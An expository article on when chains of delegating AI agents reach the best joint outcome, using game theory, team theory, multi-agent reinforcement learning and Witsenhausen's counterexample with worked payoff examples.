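# When Chains of Delegating AI Agents Reach the Best Joint Outcome

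## What a delegation chain is and what its joint optimum means

A delegation chain is a sequence of agents in which each does part of a task and passes the rest, with some information, to the next. People have long worked this way. For example, a homeowner hires a builder, the builder hires an electrician, and the electrician sends an apprentice for the cable. AI agents now do the same. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent as a large language model with access to tools, such as web services or other software, that let it act on the outside world.

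The principal is the person or agent for whom someone does a delegated task. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The handoff is whatever one agent passes to the next, such as a message, files or instructions.

Every agent after the first makes its choice after others have made theirs, and it often sees only part of what they chose. The value of the finished work depends on all the choices together, so a plan that looks sensible to the first agent may be a bad one given what the last agent will do with it. Three bodies of theory help explain when such a chain reaches the outcome with the highest total value and what prevents it from doing so. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Team theory studies groups whose members want the same thing but know different things. Contract theory studies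 how to reward people whose interests or knowledge differ from those of whoever pays them.

### What delegation involves

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, in which the delegator also transfers authority to act and responsibility for the result. Dividing the task into parts is only one step in this process. The two sides also need clear roles and limits, a clear statement of intent and some grounds for trust. The paper leaves out routine calls from one piece of software to another, where there is little to decide.

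Delegations differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. In what Tomašev and colleagues call atomic execution, an agent carries out a narrow, strict specification. In open-ended delegation, the agent may break up the objective itself and pursue subgoals, and its task may even be to find other agents to do the work. The difference matters in a chain because an agent under a complete specification has no choices to make, so anything that goes wrong originates further up the chain.

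Tasks also differ in how easily the delegator can check the result. A machine can check a mathematical proof, so the delegator doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. Open-ended research has no such test, so the delegator must either trust the agent or supervise it closely. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task repeatedly until each piece can be checked with the available methods.

Checking gets harder with a third agent. Suppose A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A has an agreement only with B and may be unable to monitor C, and B may prefer not to reveal who C is. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report on it. A would then examine B's own work and whether B checked C's work properly. Liability follows the same path, so A holds B liable for a loss that began with C, and B in turn holds C liable. For long chains, they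 also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

The goal may change as it passes down the chain. When one agent sets a subtask for another, it defines the other's goal, and Miehling and colleagues argue that the human's original request constrains each intermediate goal less as the chain grows. Tomašev and colleagues describe how this can happen without any ill will. An agent that accepts every instruction within a wide range will also accept a slightly wrong one and pass it on. Neither group measured how fast a goal drifts, but their arguments are reason enough not to assume that the agents share a goal merely because one person started the chain.

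### Three systems from 2026

The systems that companies and researchers documented in 2026 use simpler mechanisms than signed reports and liability clauses. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had a large group of agents write a web browser more or less from scratch. Wilson Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design the company settled on. A root planner is responsible for all of the user's instructions and writes no code. When it decides that its job can be divided, it starts subplanners, each of which is fully responsible for one part and may divide that part again. Workers pick up the resulting tasks. Each worker has its own copy of the code, doesn't communicate with any other agent and has no information about the larger system. When it finishes, it writes a single handoff to the planner that requested the work, covering what it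 did, where it departed from the task and any concerns. The planner can then use the handoff to plan again.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, works on a smaller scale, with delegated agents that its documentation calls subagents. An ordinary subagent does not see the conversation so far or the files its parent has already read. It starts from a message written by its parent, usually along with the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the code, and it returns a summary. One variety, the fork, starts with its parent's entire conversation instead. Subagents can start other subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, and an agent at the limit has to do its work itself. A user can also ask for several subagents in sequence, in which case each reports to the main agent, which passes the context it judges relevant to the next.

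*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for long research questions on the web and describes its delegation step in symbols. *H* is everything the main agent has thought, done and observed so far. To delegate, the main agent writes a brief *b*. The subagent receives only *b*, not *H*, and ends by writing a report *r*. The main agent sees *r* but not the steps that led to it. Subagents in this system cannot delegate further, so each chain runs from the main agent to a subagent and back.

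All three descriptions come from the people who built the systems, so they are good evidence of who passes what to whom but weaker evidence of how well the delegation works. They also show that real delegation tends to form a tree. A chain is one path through the tree, from the user's request down to a worker. Workers report back up the tree, so a planner often acts again after a worker has finished.

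### Chains, simultaneous choices and single agents

Two agents may work side by side without forming a chain. Game theory orders choices by what each agent knows when it chooses. If the builder of one component cannot find out what the builder of another has chosen, their choices count as simultaneous, even when one acts an hour later.

Cursor ran into a case of this later in 2026, with a newer version of its system. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that two planners, each unaware of the other, built the same idea in different places and in different ways. The company calls this split-brain design. Each planner was a link in a chain leading up to the root, but the two chose simultaneously in relation to each other. Cursor's remedy was to have agents write their decisions into shared design documents and tie the code to them, so that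 a later agent could see what an earlier one had settled.

Agents do not form a delegation chain just by seeing one another's work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's first attempt, in which all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. They could see one another's claims, but no agent assigned work to another. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three, mostly because they were waiting for access to the file, and they avoided hard tasks in favor of small, safe changes. Lin attributes the avoidance to the lack of hierarchy. That may be right, but Cursor changed several things between versions and ran no controlled comparison.

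A chain is harder to distinguish from one agent working in steps. A single agent that plans on Monday and builds on Tuesday keeps its goal and its notes, while the next agent in a chain has only the handoff and may have a different goal. Lan and colleagues say that their system, SearchSwarm, can count as a single agent managing its memory, since every subagent is the same model started afresh. But whether the work ends well depends on whether the agent that chooses next has the previous agent's information and goal, and it matters little whether the two run on the same model. By that test a SearchSwarm subagent is a separate link, because it lacks the main agent's history. A fork in Claude Code starts with everything its parent had, so it is much closer to one agent taking another step.

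### Joint optimum, team optimum and second best

Take a chain with two agents. A planner picks either a simple design (S) or a general one (G). A builder sees the design and then works either quickly (Q) or thoroughly (T). A simple design needs no great care, and thorough work on it costs more than it adds. A general design is worth a good deal when the builder does it properly and breaks down when the builder rushes it. The four outcomes have these joint values:

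| | Quick work (Q) | Thorough work (T) |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple design (S)** | 6 | 5 |
| **General design (G)** | 2 | 10 |

Joint value means the total value of an outcome to everyone counted, after costs. Cursor had its newer system rebuild the database program SQLite from the manual alone, and The Decoder reports that four combinations of models got perfect test scores, at prices from $1,339 to $10,565. If the results were equally good, the cheapest run had the highest joint value. Delegation also adds the costs of negotiating, contracting and checking, which Tomašev and colleagues note can exceed the value of a short, simple task.

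The joint optimum is the plan that someone who knew all the relevant facts would choose to maximize joint value. In the table, this is GT, with a joint value of 10.

Agents seldom know all the relevant facts, so team theory uses a lower benchmark called the team optimum, which is the highest expected joint value attainable when each agent can use only the information it has. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner will drop the product after a week, which would make GT worth 0 and leave the other three values unchanged. The owner knows whether this will happen but left it out of the brief, and the agents have no way to ask. With full knowledge, the agents would choose GT for a lasting product and SQ for a short-lived one, which gives (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 on average. Without that knowledge, they get 6 for certain from SQ and only (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 on average from GT, so their team optimum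 is 6. Neither agent has made a mistake. The expected value is 2 lower because the owner left the information out of the brief.

A third standard, the second best, applies when agents may have their own reasons to depart from the plan. It is the highest value attainable when agents must also have reasons to act and report as wanted. If a builder would gain by working quickly and calling the work thorough, the owner can't use a plan that depends on the builder's honesty. The owner has to pay for checks, offer a reward large enough to make the builder prefer thorough work, or accept a different outcome.

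Each yardstick adds a restriction to the one before it, so when measured in joint value, the second best cannot exceed the team optimum, and the team optimum cannot exceed the joint optimum. Contract theorists often measure the second best instead by what the principal has left after paying the agents. A payment transfers value from the principal to an agent without changing the total, so the contract that is best for the principal may fall short of the best joint value.

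The yardsticks should be kept separate because falling short of each one requires a different fix. In the example with the incomplete brief, a chain that earns 6 is already doing as well as its information allows, so a bonus for the builder would not help. Adding one more sentence to the brief would raise the average to 8.

### Whose value goes into the total

Calculating a chain's joint value requires a list of the people whose gains and losses count. The list is short when one owner runs the whole chain. Cursor chose the goal of the browser project, ran all the agents and paid for them, so the joint value was what the browser and the lessons from the project were worth to Cursor, minus what the project cost. That cost already includes the computing used by the language models, and counting it doesn't require deciding whether the models have interests.

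Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change in markets where agents act for different people and organizations, whose objectives the other side does not know. When a chain involves several owners, its joint value is the sum of its value to all of them. It should also include the value to any human to whom an agent hands work. Software already assigns tasks to drivers and warehouse workers, and Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links such systems to stress and worse jobs. Leaving those workers out can make the total look high.

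When more than one person counts, the highest total is a different standard from Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. If the only possible plans are one that gives two owners 3 each and one that gives the first owner 10 and the second nothing, both are Pareto efficient, because switching from either plan to the other hurts one of the owners. The second plan has the higher total, 10 rather than 6. The outcome with the highest total is always Pareto efficient, since a change that helped one person and hurt nobody would raise the total, but a Pareto efficient outcome can have a total far below the highest.

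When value moves between people as easily as money, the efficient plans are the ones with the highest total, and payments determine who gets what. For example, if the first owner can hand over 4 of the 10, the two end with 6 and 4, which both prefer to 3 each, so the plan with 3 each is no longer efficient. When value doesn't move that easily, the plan with the highest total may leave somebody with nothing. Whether that is acceptable is a question of fairness, which the total doesn't measure.

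Tomašev and colleagues also use the term Pareto optimality, but they apply it to a single delegator weighing speed, cost, quality and privacy. The delegator looks for an option that no other option beats on one of these without doing worse on another. This definition covers only one party's preferences, so it doesn't determine which outcome several parties should want.

### Solving the example

We return to the planner and the builder, with the original table and no uncertainty. We assume that both know the table and want the highest joint value, and that the builder sees the design before starting work.

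The history at an agent's turn consists of all the choices made before it. The planner moves first and has an empty history. The builder faces one of two histories, S or G, and a full plan for the builder has to give an answer to each. That makes four possible plans for the builder and two for the planner, with these joint values:

| | Q after either design | Q after S, T after G | T after S, Q after G | T after either design |
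|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner picks S** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| **Planner picks G** | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own plan alone. Three of the eight combinations of plans are Nash equilibria. Two of them lead to GT, the outcome worth 10 that both agents want. In these, the planner picks G, and the builder either matches its work to the design or works thoroughly on any design. In the third, which is worth only 6, the planner picks S and the builder plans to work quickly on any design. The planner has no reason to switch to G, because G followed by quick work would yield 2. The builder has no reason to switch either, because quick work is the best response to S and its plan for G is never used.

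A builder with this goal would not carry out its intention to rush a general design, because after G, thorough work would yield 10 and quick work only 2. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such intentions. It is a set of plans in which every agent would make the best choice for itself after every possible history, including those that never occur. The only such combination in the table has the planner pick G and the builder answer S with Q and G with T. If the builder is instead thorough with everything, the chain still ends at GT, but the plans are not subgame perfect, because after S the builder would get 5 from thorough work when quick work would give it 6.

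Backward induction finds this equilibrium directly by solving the choices from last to first. The builder chooses last. After S, it works quickly, because that yields 6 rather than 5. After G, it works thoroughly, because that yields 10 rather than 2. The planner therefore compares 6 for S with 10 for G and picks G, so the chain ends at GT.

The calculation depends on every one of the assumptions. The builder could see the design before choosing. If it couldn't, the two choices would have been simultaneous, and SQ would have been an equilibrium alongside GT, with no later turn to rule it out. The builder also cared about the joint value, whereas a builder concerned with the effort it had to put into thorough work might have preferred to hurry. Finally, the planner relied on the builder to compare 2 with 10 correctly. A planner that doubted this might sensibly choose S. If it expects quick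 work on a general design with probability *p*, then G is worth 10 − 8*p* on average, which is less than the 6 from S when *p* exceeds one half.

So we can ask precisely which assumptions about the agents' goals, each agent's knowledge at its turn, and each agent's reasoning make a delegation chain end at GT.

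## Agents with one shared goal who see every earlier choice

The planner and the builder reached GT because of what we assumed about them. The same reasoning guarantees the joint optimum in a chain of any length if the agents meet four conditions. They all value outcomes alike, so each ranks outcomes by joint value. At its turn, each agent knows the history and every other fact that affects the value of the result. Each correctly predicts how later agents will respond to anything it might do. And each picks the option that, given those predictions, leads to the highest joint value. The chain must also have a last agent, so that the calculation has a starting point, and a finite number of options at each turn, so that there is always a best one.

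### Proof by backward induction

Let *a*ₖ be the choice of agent *k*, for *k* from 1 to *n*, and let *v*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) be the joint value of the outcome. Let *W*ₖ(*h*) be the joint value the chain reaches when agent *k* faces history *h* and agents *k* through *n* behave as assumed. We want to show that *W*ₖ(*h*) is the highest joint value still attainable after *h*.

We start with the last agent. It knows the history and the facts, so it can work out *v*(*h*, *a*ₙ) for each option and picks the one with the highest value. No agent chooses after it, so no better outcome is attainable from *h*.

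Now suppose the claim holds for agent *k*+1. Agent *k* predicts that if it picks *a*ₖ, the chain will end at *W*ₖ₊₁(*h*, *a*ₖ), and it picks the option for which this number is highest:

*W*ₖ(*h*) = max over *a*ₖ of *W*ₖ₊₁(*h*, *a*ₖ)

Every outcome still attainable after *h* begins with some choice *a*ₖ, and its value is at most *W*ₖ₊₁(*h*, *a*ₖ), which is at most *W*ₖ(*h*). The claim therefore holds for agent *k* too. Repeating this step reaches agent 1, whose history is empty, so every outcome is still attainable. The chain therefore ends at the joint optimum.

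In this notation, the earlier calculation for the planner and the builder becomes *W*₂(S) = max(6, 5) = 6 and *W*₂(G) = max(2, 10) = 10, so *W*₁ = max(6, 10) = 10.

If two options lead to the same joint value, it doesn't matter which one an agent picks or whether earlier agents predict that choice correctly. The order of the agents doesn't matter either, as long as changing it leaves their options unchanged. For example, suppose the builder commits to a way of working first and the planner then picks a design. The planner would pick S after Q, for a joint value of 6, and G after T, for a joint value of 10. The builder therefore picks T, and the chain ends at GT again.

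If no agent knows some relevant fact but all have the same beliefs about it, the proof works with expected values in place of known ones, so the chain reaches the team optimum.

Correct prediction is the hardest condition to meet. The builder has nobody to predict, but the planner must know what the builder would do after either design. It can work this out if it knows that the builder shares its goal, has the same facts and chooses well. In a chain of three, the first agent must also know that the second predicts the third correctly, and longer chains require more knowledge of this kind. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five options each can produce 5¹⁰ outcomes, or almost 9.8 million, and backward induction may have to compare them all.

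### What the builder gains by seeing the design

If the planner and the builder choose at the same time, both GT and SQ are equilibria. The planner does better with S if it thinks the probability of quick work is above 5/9, and the builder does better with Q if it thinks the probability of a simple design is above 8/9. Two agents that have always made simple things quickly could keep doing so indefinitely, because each would correctly predict the other's choice and neither could do better by changing alone.

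When the builder sees the design before choosing, it no longer has to guess what the planner tends to do. SQ then survives only if the builder would rush a general design, but a builder that shares the planner's goal and chooses well wouldn't do that.

Seeing the design doesn't make any new outcome possible, since the two agents could have reached GT by choosing simultaneously. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point for a team in which everyone knows the current situation. He splits one joint decision by *m* agents into *m* successive decisions, with each agent knowing the choices before its own. If everyone follows a fixed rule, a later agent's reaction to those choices amounts to another fixed rule based on the situation alone, so the split problem has the same attainable results as the original. For agents with a shared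 goal and the same facts, the benefit of seeing earlier choices is therefore that it helps them avoid getting stuck on a poor combination.

Agents can get stuck on what team theorists call a person-by-person optimum, a joint plan that no single agent can improve alone, though several changing together might. When all the agents have the same goal, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. The best joint plan is always a person-by-person optimum, but a person-by-person optimum may not be the best joint plan. *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that such a plan may offer no guarantee of quality, and the example shows why. If we raise the value of GT from 10 to 1,000, SQ is still worth only 6, yet it remains a person-by-person optimum when the agents choose simultaneously.

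### Searching one agent at a time

Engineers who control teams of robots often lack the computing time to compare every joint plan. Bertsekas illustrates the problem with spiders chasing a fly on a grid. Each spider knows where the other spiders and the fly are, and at each step it can stay put or move to a neighboring square, so it has up to five options. A team of *m* spiders has about 5ᵐ joint moves, so ten spiders have almost 9.8 million. If the spiders decide one after another and each considers only its own moves, the team evaluates only 50. In general, the number of evaluations falls from the product of the agents' option counts to their sum.

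Bertsekas's method, multiagent rollout, starts from a base policy, an existing rule that a computer can easily simulate. The spiders' base policy might be to take the shortest path to the fly. At each step, the first agent simulates each of its options, assuming that the other agents follow the base policy now and that everyone follows it afterwards. It picks the option with the best expected result. Each later agent does the same, taking its predecessors' new choices as fixed. The method requires all the agents to know the current state, choose in order, and know what their predecessors have chosen. *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (2020) extends the method to repair robots that cannot observe the whole state and work from probabilities about it.

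The resulting policy is never worse than the base policy. Suppose two agents act at one step. The second could have kept its base action, so its choice is at least as good as that action, given what the first one did. The first could also have kept its base action, so its choice is at least as good as that action, given a second agent on the base policy. Together, their choices do at least as well as the two base actions. The same holds at every later step, and backward induction from the last step extends the result to the whole task.

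Multiagent rollout saves so much computing because it predicts later choices more crudely than backward induction does. Each agent assumes that its successors will follow the base policy, although they will in fact improve on it. Suppose the base policy has the planner pick S and the builder always work quickly. The planner compares 6 for S with 2 for G followed by quick work, and keeps S. The builder then keeps Q. A search through all four combinations would have found GT.

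Bertsekas recognizes that his method cannot improve a base policy that is already a person-by-person optimum, however far that policy is from the best plan. He speculates that base policies will seldom be such optima in practice, because they are usually simple rules. That seems reasonable for spiders that take the shortest path, since nobody has adjusted them to one another, but less so for agents that have already adapted to each other, as the planner and builder have at SQ.

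From other starting points, it is unclear how much the team loses by having agents decide one at a time. *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning* (2022) notes that searching all combinations at once takes far more computing, and that nobody knows in general whether it yields a better policy.

### Learning one agent at a time

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to earn more. When several agents learn from one shared reward, it is hard to tell how much each agent's action contributed. Researchers deal with this by measuring an action's advantage, which is how much more reward the team can expect if an agent takes that action instead of following its current policy.

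For a chain, let *Q*ₘ be the expected total reward when the first *m* agents take particular actions, the remaining agents follow their current policies, and everyone follows current policies afterwards. *Q*₀ is then the value of the current policies with no changes. The advantage of agent *m*'s action, given its predecessors' actions, is *A*ₘ = *Q*ₘ − *Q*ₘ₋₁. The advantage of the whole joint action is *Q*ₙ − *Q*₀, and it equals the sum of the agents' advantages:

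*A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*ₙ = (*Q*₁ − *Q*₀) + (*Q*₂ − *Q*₁) + … + (*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₙ₋₁) = *Q*ₙ − *Q*₀

The proof is that the sum telescopes: every term between *Q*₀ and *Q*ₙ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only *Q*₀ and *Q*ₙ remain. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this multi-agent advantage decomposition holds for any team with a shared reward and for any order of the agents. So if each agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage given the earlier agents' actions, the joint action is an improvement.

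The decomposition doesn't guarantee that such a search will find the best joint action. The table shows how GT looks from two starting points. In the first, the planner picks each design half the time, and the builder works each way half the time, whatever the design. In the second, the planner picks S and the builder always works quickly.

| Current policies | Current value | Advantage of G | Advantage of T after G | Joint advantage of GT |
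|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both random | 5.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| S, always quick | 6 | −4 | 8 | 4 |

From the random start, G is worth (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 on average, slightly above the current 5.75, so the planner picks it. The builder then gains 4 by working thoroughly, and the chain reaches 10. From the second start, the sum is equally correct, but G looks 4 worse than S to the planner. The planner never picks G, so the builder never adds its 8 and learning stays at 6.

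Occasional experiments by the planner can move the chain out of a worse outcome if the builder sees the design. Suppose the planner sometimes tries the general design, G, by chance. A builder that sees the design can learn to work thoroughly on G, however rare G is, and the planner will then find that G yields 10. If the builder can't see the design, it has to work the same way every time. Thorough work then gives better results on average only if the planner chooses G more than one time in nine, so rare experiments would leave the builder working quickly.

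Kuba and colleagues use the decomposition to fix a different problem, which arises when agents update their policies at the same time. In their example, two agents each draw a number, and the shared reward is the product of the two. The first agent's numbers average −0.25 and the second's average 0.25, and each agent may shift its average by up to 1. The first agent expects a positive number from the second, so it moves up to 0.75. The second expects a negative number from the first, so it moves down to −0.75. Either move alone would have raised the expected reward, but together they lower it from about −0.06 to about −0.56. If the agents update in turn, the second responds to the first's new average of 0.75 by moving up to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94.

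Their two learning methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, therefore update the agents one after another, in a new random order each round. Each agent looks for a policy that does better given its predecessors' new policies, while the method limits how far the agent may move from its old policy. For an idealized version of the procedure, Kuba and colleagues prove that expected reward never falls from one round to the next. An agent that finds no improvement can keep its policy, which contributes zero to the sum. They also prove that the policies the procedure approaches are Nash equilibria. Since the agents share a reward, those equilibria are person-by-person optima, and SQ would qualify. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Feng and colleagues, 2022) later showed that HATRPO and HAPPO themselves belong to a family of methods with both properties.

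These guarantees concern the order in which agents learn. Once trained, agents using HAPPO act simultaneously, without seeing one another's current actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Multi-Agent Transformer, which resembles a delegation chain more closely. It uses the type of neural network behind language models, which produce each word based on the words before it. The Multi-Agent Transformer likewise chooses each agent's action based on its predecessors' actions, and the team then carries out all the actions together. The number of options to search is again the sum of the agents' option counts, rather than the product that a search over joint actions would cover.

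Wen and colleagues also write that when agents know their predecessors' actions, maximizing each agent's own advantage is equivalent to maximizing the joint advantage. The second row of the table is a counterexample. The planner's best advantage is 0, from S, and the builder's best advantage after S is also 0, from Q, yet GT has a joint advantage of 4. The definition calculates each agent's advantage using its successors' current policies. The claim would hold if it used their best responses.

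### Who should decide first

The order of the agents made no difference under the four conditions of the proof, but it can matter once agents rely on their successors' current habits. Suppose the planner picks each design half the time, as before, but the builder starts out working quickly 60 percent of the time whatever the design. If the planner decides first, it expects 5.6 from S and 5.2 from G, so it picks S. The builder then picks Q, and the chain ends at 6. If the builder decides first, it expects 4 from Q and 7.5 from T, so it picks T. The planner then picks G, and the chain ends at 10.

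In *Order Matters*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied the order in which agents update their policies. They point out that HAPPO's guarantee covers the team only after every agent has updated, so one agent's update may undo part of what its predecessors gained. Their method, A2PO, extends the guarantee to each update by correcting each agent's estimates for the changes its predecessors made. On nine maps of a StarCraft benchmark, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle, A2PO won 96.9 percent of games overall, compared with 88.7 percent for MAPPO, which updates all agents at once, and 81.9 percent for HAPPO. Sequential updating alone therefore gave no advantage in this test, but the agents in each team shared one set of parameters, a restriction that Kuba and colleagues designed HAPPO to work without. The best update order that Wang and colleagues tested alternated between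 the agent with the largest expected advantage in absolute value and an agent drawn at random.

Two studies from 2025 changed the order in which agents choose their actions. In *PMAT*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the Multi-Agent Transformer, acknowledge that picking actions with positive advantages fails to maximize the joint advantage. They attribute this to a poor choice of order. Trying every order is impractical, since ten agents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Their system instead learns to score what each agent observes and lets agents with higher scores choose earlier. In their simulated football example, a player with a clear view of the goal first decides to shoot. The teammate with the ball then decides to pass to that player, even though the pass happens before the shot.

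Takayama and Fujita (2025), in *AOAD-MAT*, have their system predict, after each agent's choice, which agent should choose next. Both studies used the ordinary Multi-Agent Transformer as a baseline:

| Study | Task and measure | Learned order | Multi-Agent Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | StarCraft, 10 units against 11 of the same kind (win rate) | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | StarCraft, mixed units on the map MMM2 (win rate) | 85.0% | 75.0% |
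| Hu and colleagues | Football, passing and shooting (average score) | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Hu and colleagues | Football, counterattack (average score) | 0.899 | 0.780 |
| Takayama and Fujita | Running robot with six joints, one agent per joint (average reward) | 13,686 | 11,970 |

The gain in StarCraft was larger on the map with mixed units. Hu and colleagues argue that order should matter most there, because agents with different roles depend more on one another. They also tested a random order, which made learning less stable and did worse than the learned order.

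The size of these gains is less certain. On the MMM2 map, the ordinary Multi-Agent Transformer reached a 100 percent win rate in Takayama and Fujita's tests but only 75 percent in Hu and colleagues' tests, so differences in training may matter as much as the order does. On the running robot, Takayama and Fujita raised the ordinary system's reward to 12,778 just by tuning its training settings, which is almost half of the total gain. The remaining difference of 908 is smaller than the standard deviation they report for either system. They also found that a fixed order from the rear foot to the front worked better than the reverse, and that fixed orders did slightly better than random ones. On their StarCraft maps, almost every system reached 100 percent. On one map with mixed units, the ordinary system had the higher average win rate over the best half of its evaluations, 99.2 percent against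 95.3.

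## Shared goals with incomplete handoffs

The guarantee for agents with a shared goal required each agent to know the earlier choices and every other fact that affects the value of the result. Few handoffs provide all this information. A subagent in SearchSwarm, for example, receives a brief but not the main agent's history. Even an agent that sees all of its predecessor's actions may not have the information that led to them, much as a supplier sees a shop's orders but not the sales behind them.

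### A job whose size only the planner knows

Suppose the planner and the builder face a job that is equally likely to be small or large, and only the planner can see which. Both know the joint values:

| | SQ | ST | GQ | GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small job** | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Large job** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The joint optimum is SQ for a small job and GT for a large one, which gives (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 on average. The agents can reach it if the builder sees the design. The planner picks S for small jobs and G for large ones, and the builder works quickly on S and thoroughly on G. Nobody tells the builder the size of the job, but it can infer the size from the design.

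If the handoff leaves out the design, the builder has to work the same way every time. The planner's best designs average (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 if the builder always works quickly and (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5 if it always works thoroughly, so the team optimum without a report is 7.5.

An unreliable report can be worse than none. Suppose the report names the wrong design with probability *e*, whichever design the planner picked. If the builder trusts it, a small job yields 6 when the report is right and 5 when it is wrong, and a large job yields 10 or 2. The average is:

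½[6(1 − *e*) + 5*e*] + ½[10(1 − *e*) + 2*e*] = 8 − 4.5*e*

This falls below 7.5 when *e* exceeds 1/9. The builder should therefore ignore a report that is wrong more than one time in nine and work thoroughly on everything. (A report that is wrong more than eight times in nine becomes useful again, because the builder can do the opposite.)

Whether the builder should trust a report depends on which errors it contains as well as how often they occur. Mistaking a simple design for a general one lowers the payoff by 1, while the reverse mistake lowers it by 8. If the only errors are simple designs reported as general, the average payoff is 8 − 0.5*e*, so the builder never does worse by trusting the report.

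If GQ on a small job were worth 7 in the table instead of 1, the planner would have a reason to pick a worse design. With full knowledge, the agents would choose GQ for small jobs and GT for large ones, averaging 8.5. But the builder would then see a general design every time and couldn't tell which jobs to rush. The planner does better by picking S for small jobs, which lowers the value of those jobs by 1 but lets the builder recognize them. The average is then 8, the team optimum. If the handoff also stated the size of the job, the planner could pick the better design for every job and the chain would average 8.5.

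### Which information structures keep the problem tractable

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner built team theory around the information structure, which describes who knows what at each turn. In the simplest case, a static team, no agent's choice affects what another agent observes. Radner showed in 1962 that, under mild conditions, any person-by-person optimum of a static team is also the team optimum if the joint value is a smooth, concave function of the choices (roughly, a single rounded hill). This result doesn't cover the original table for the planner and the builder, because that table has two separate peaks, SQ and GT.

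An information structure is classical if each agent knows everything that its predecessors knew and chose. The chain then works like a single agent with perfect memory, and backward induction finds the team optimum. A fork in Claude Code is close to this case.

A partially nested structure requires less sharing. If one agent's choice affects what another agent observes, the second must know everything the first knew. Agents whose choices don't affect each other's observations don't need to share anything. Two workers on separate parts of a program therefore don't need to share notes with each other, as long as any agent that builds on their work receives both sets.

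Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu showed in 1972 why this is enough for an important class of problems. An agent that knows what its predecessor knew, and which rule its predecessor followed, can work out what the predecessor did and subtract the effect of that action from what it observes. The agent learns nothing new from the action, so the problem reduces to a static team. Lu and Li (2026) summarize the result in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. If the costs are quadratic and the uncertainty is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), the best rules are linear, meaning that each agent multiplies its observations by fixed numbers and adds them up.

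In a non-classical structure, one agent's choice affects what a later agent observes, but the later agent lacks some of what the first one knew. The planner and the builder are in this position when only the planner can see the size of the job. So are an ordinary subagent and its parent. This doesn't always lower the result, since the chain earned the full 8 in the first version of the example. But each agent has to consider both the direct value of its choice and what later agents will infer from it, which makes the best plan much harder to find.

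### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed how hard it can be to find the best joint strategy when handoffs are incomplete, using a problem with only two agents who each make one choice. Linear rules are not optimal in this problem, although control theorists had expected them to remain optimal when several controllers share the work. The problem meets all the usual conditions for linear rules to be optimal, except that its information structure is non-classical.

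A starting number *X*₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees *X*₀ exactly and adds a number *U*₁ to it, which gives *X*₁ = *X*₀ + *U*₁. The second controller sees *Y* = *X*₁ + *N*, where *N* is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then subtracts a number *U*₂, leaving *X*₂ = *X*₁ − *U*₂. Both controllers want to minimize the same expected cost:

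*J* = *k*² E[*U*₁²] + E[*X*₂²]

The first term penalizes the first controller's move, and the second penalizes ending away from zero. The first controller has perfect information. The second sees the state imprecisely, but its move carries no penalty. The whole cost comes from the first controller's inability to send *X*₀ to the second. If it could, it would do nothing, the second would subtract *X*₀, and the cost would be 0.

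Researchers usually compare solutions at *k* = 0.2 and σ = 5, which *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) describes as the most studied case. If the first controller does nothing and the second makes its best guess, the cost is about 0.962. If the first cancels *X*₀ completely, the cost is 1. The best linear rules are close to these extremes and have a cost of 0.96.

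Witsenhausen's own rule was a single step. The first controller moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 rarely makes one look like the other, so the second controller knows *X*₁ almost exactly and can cancel it. The total cost falls to about 0.404, nearly all of which is the price of the first controller's moves. A staircase with more steps shortens those moves while keeping the levels far enough apart for the second controller to distinguish. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, list the earlier records and add a rule with five slightly sloping steps:

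| First controller's rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| One step on each side of zero | 0.404 |
| Two steps on each side | 0.190 |
| Five sloping steps on each side | 0.16692 |

(They give 0.961852 for the best linear rule, but minimizing the cost formula over linear rules gives 0.96.)

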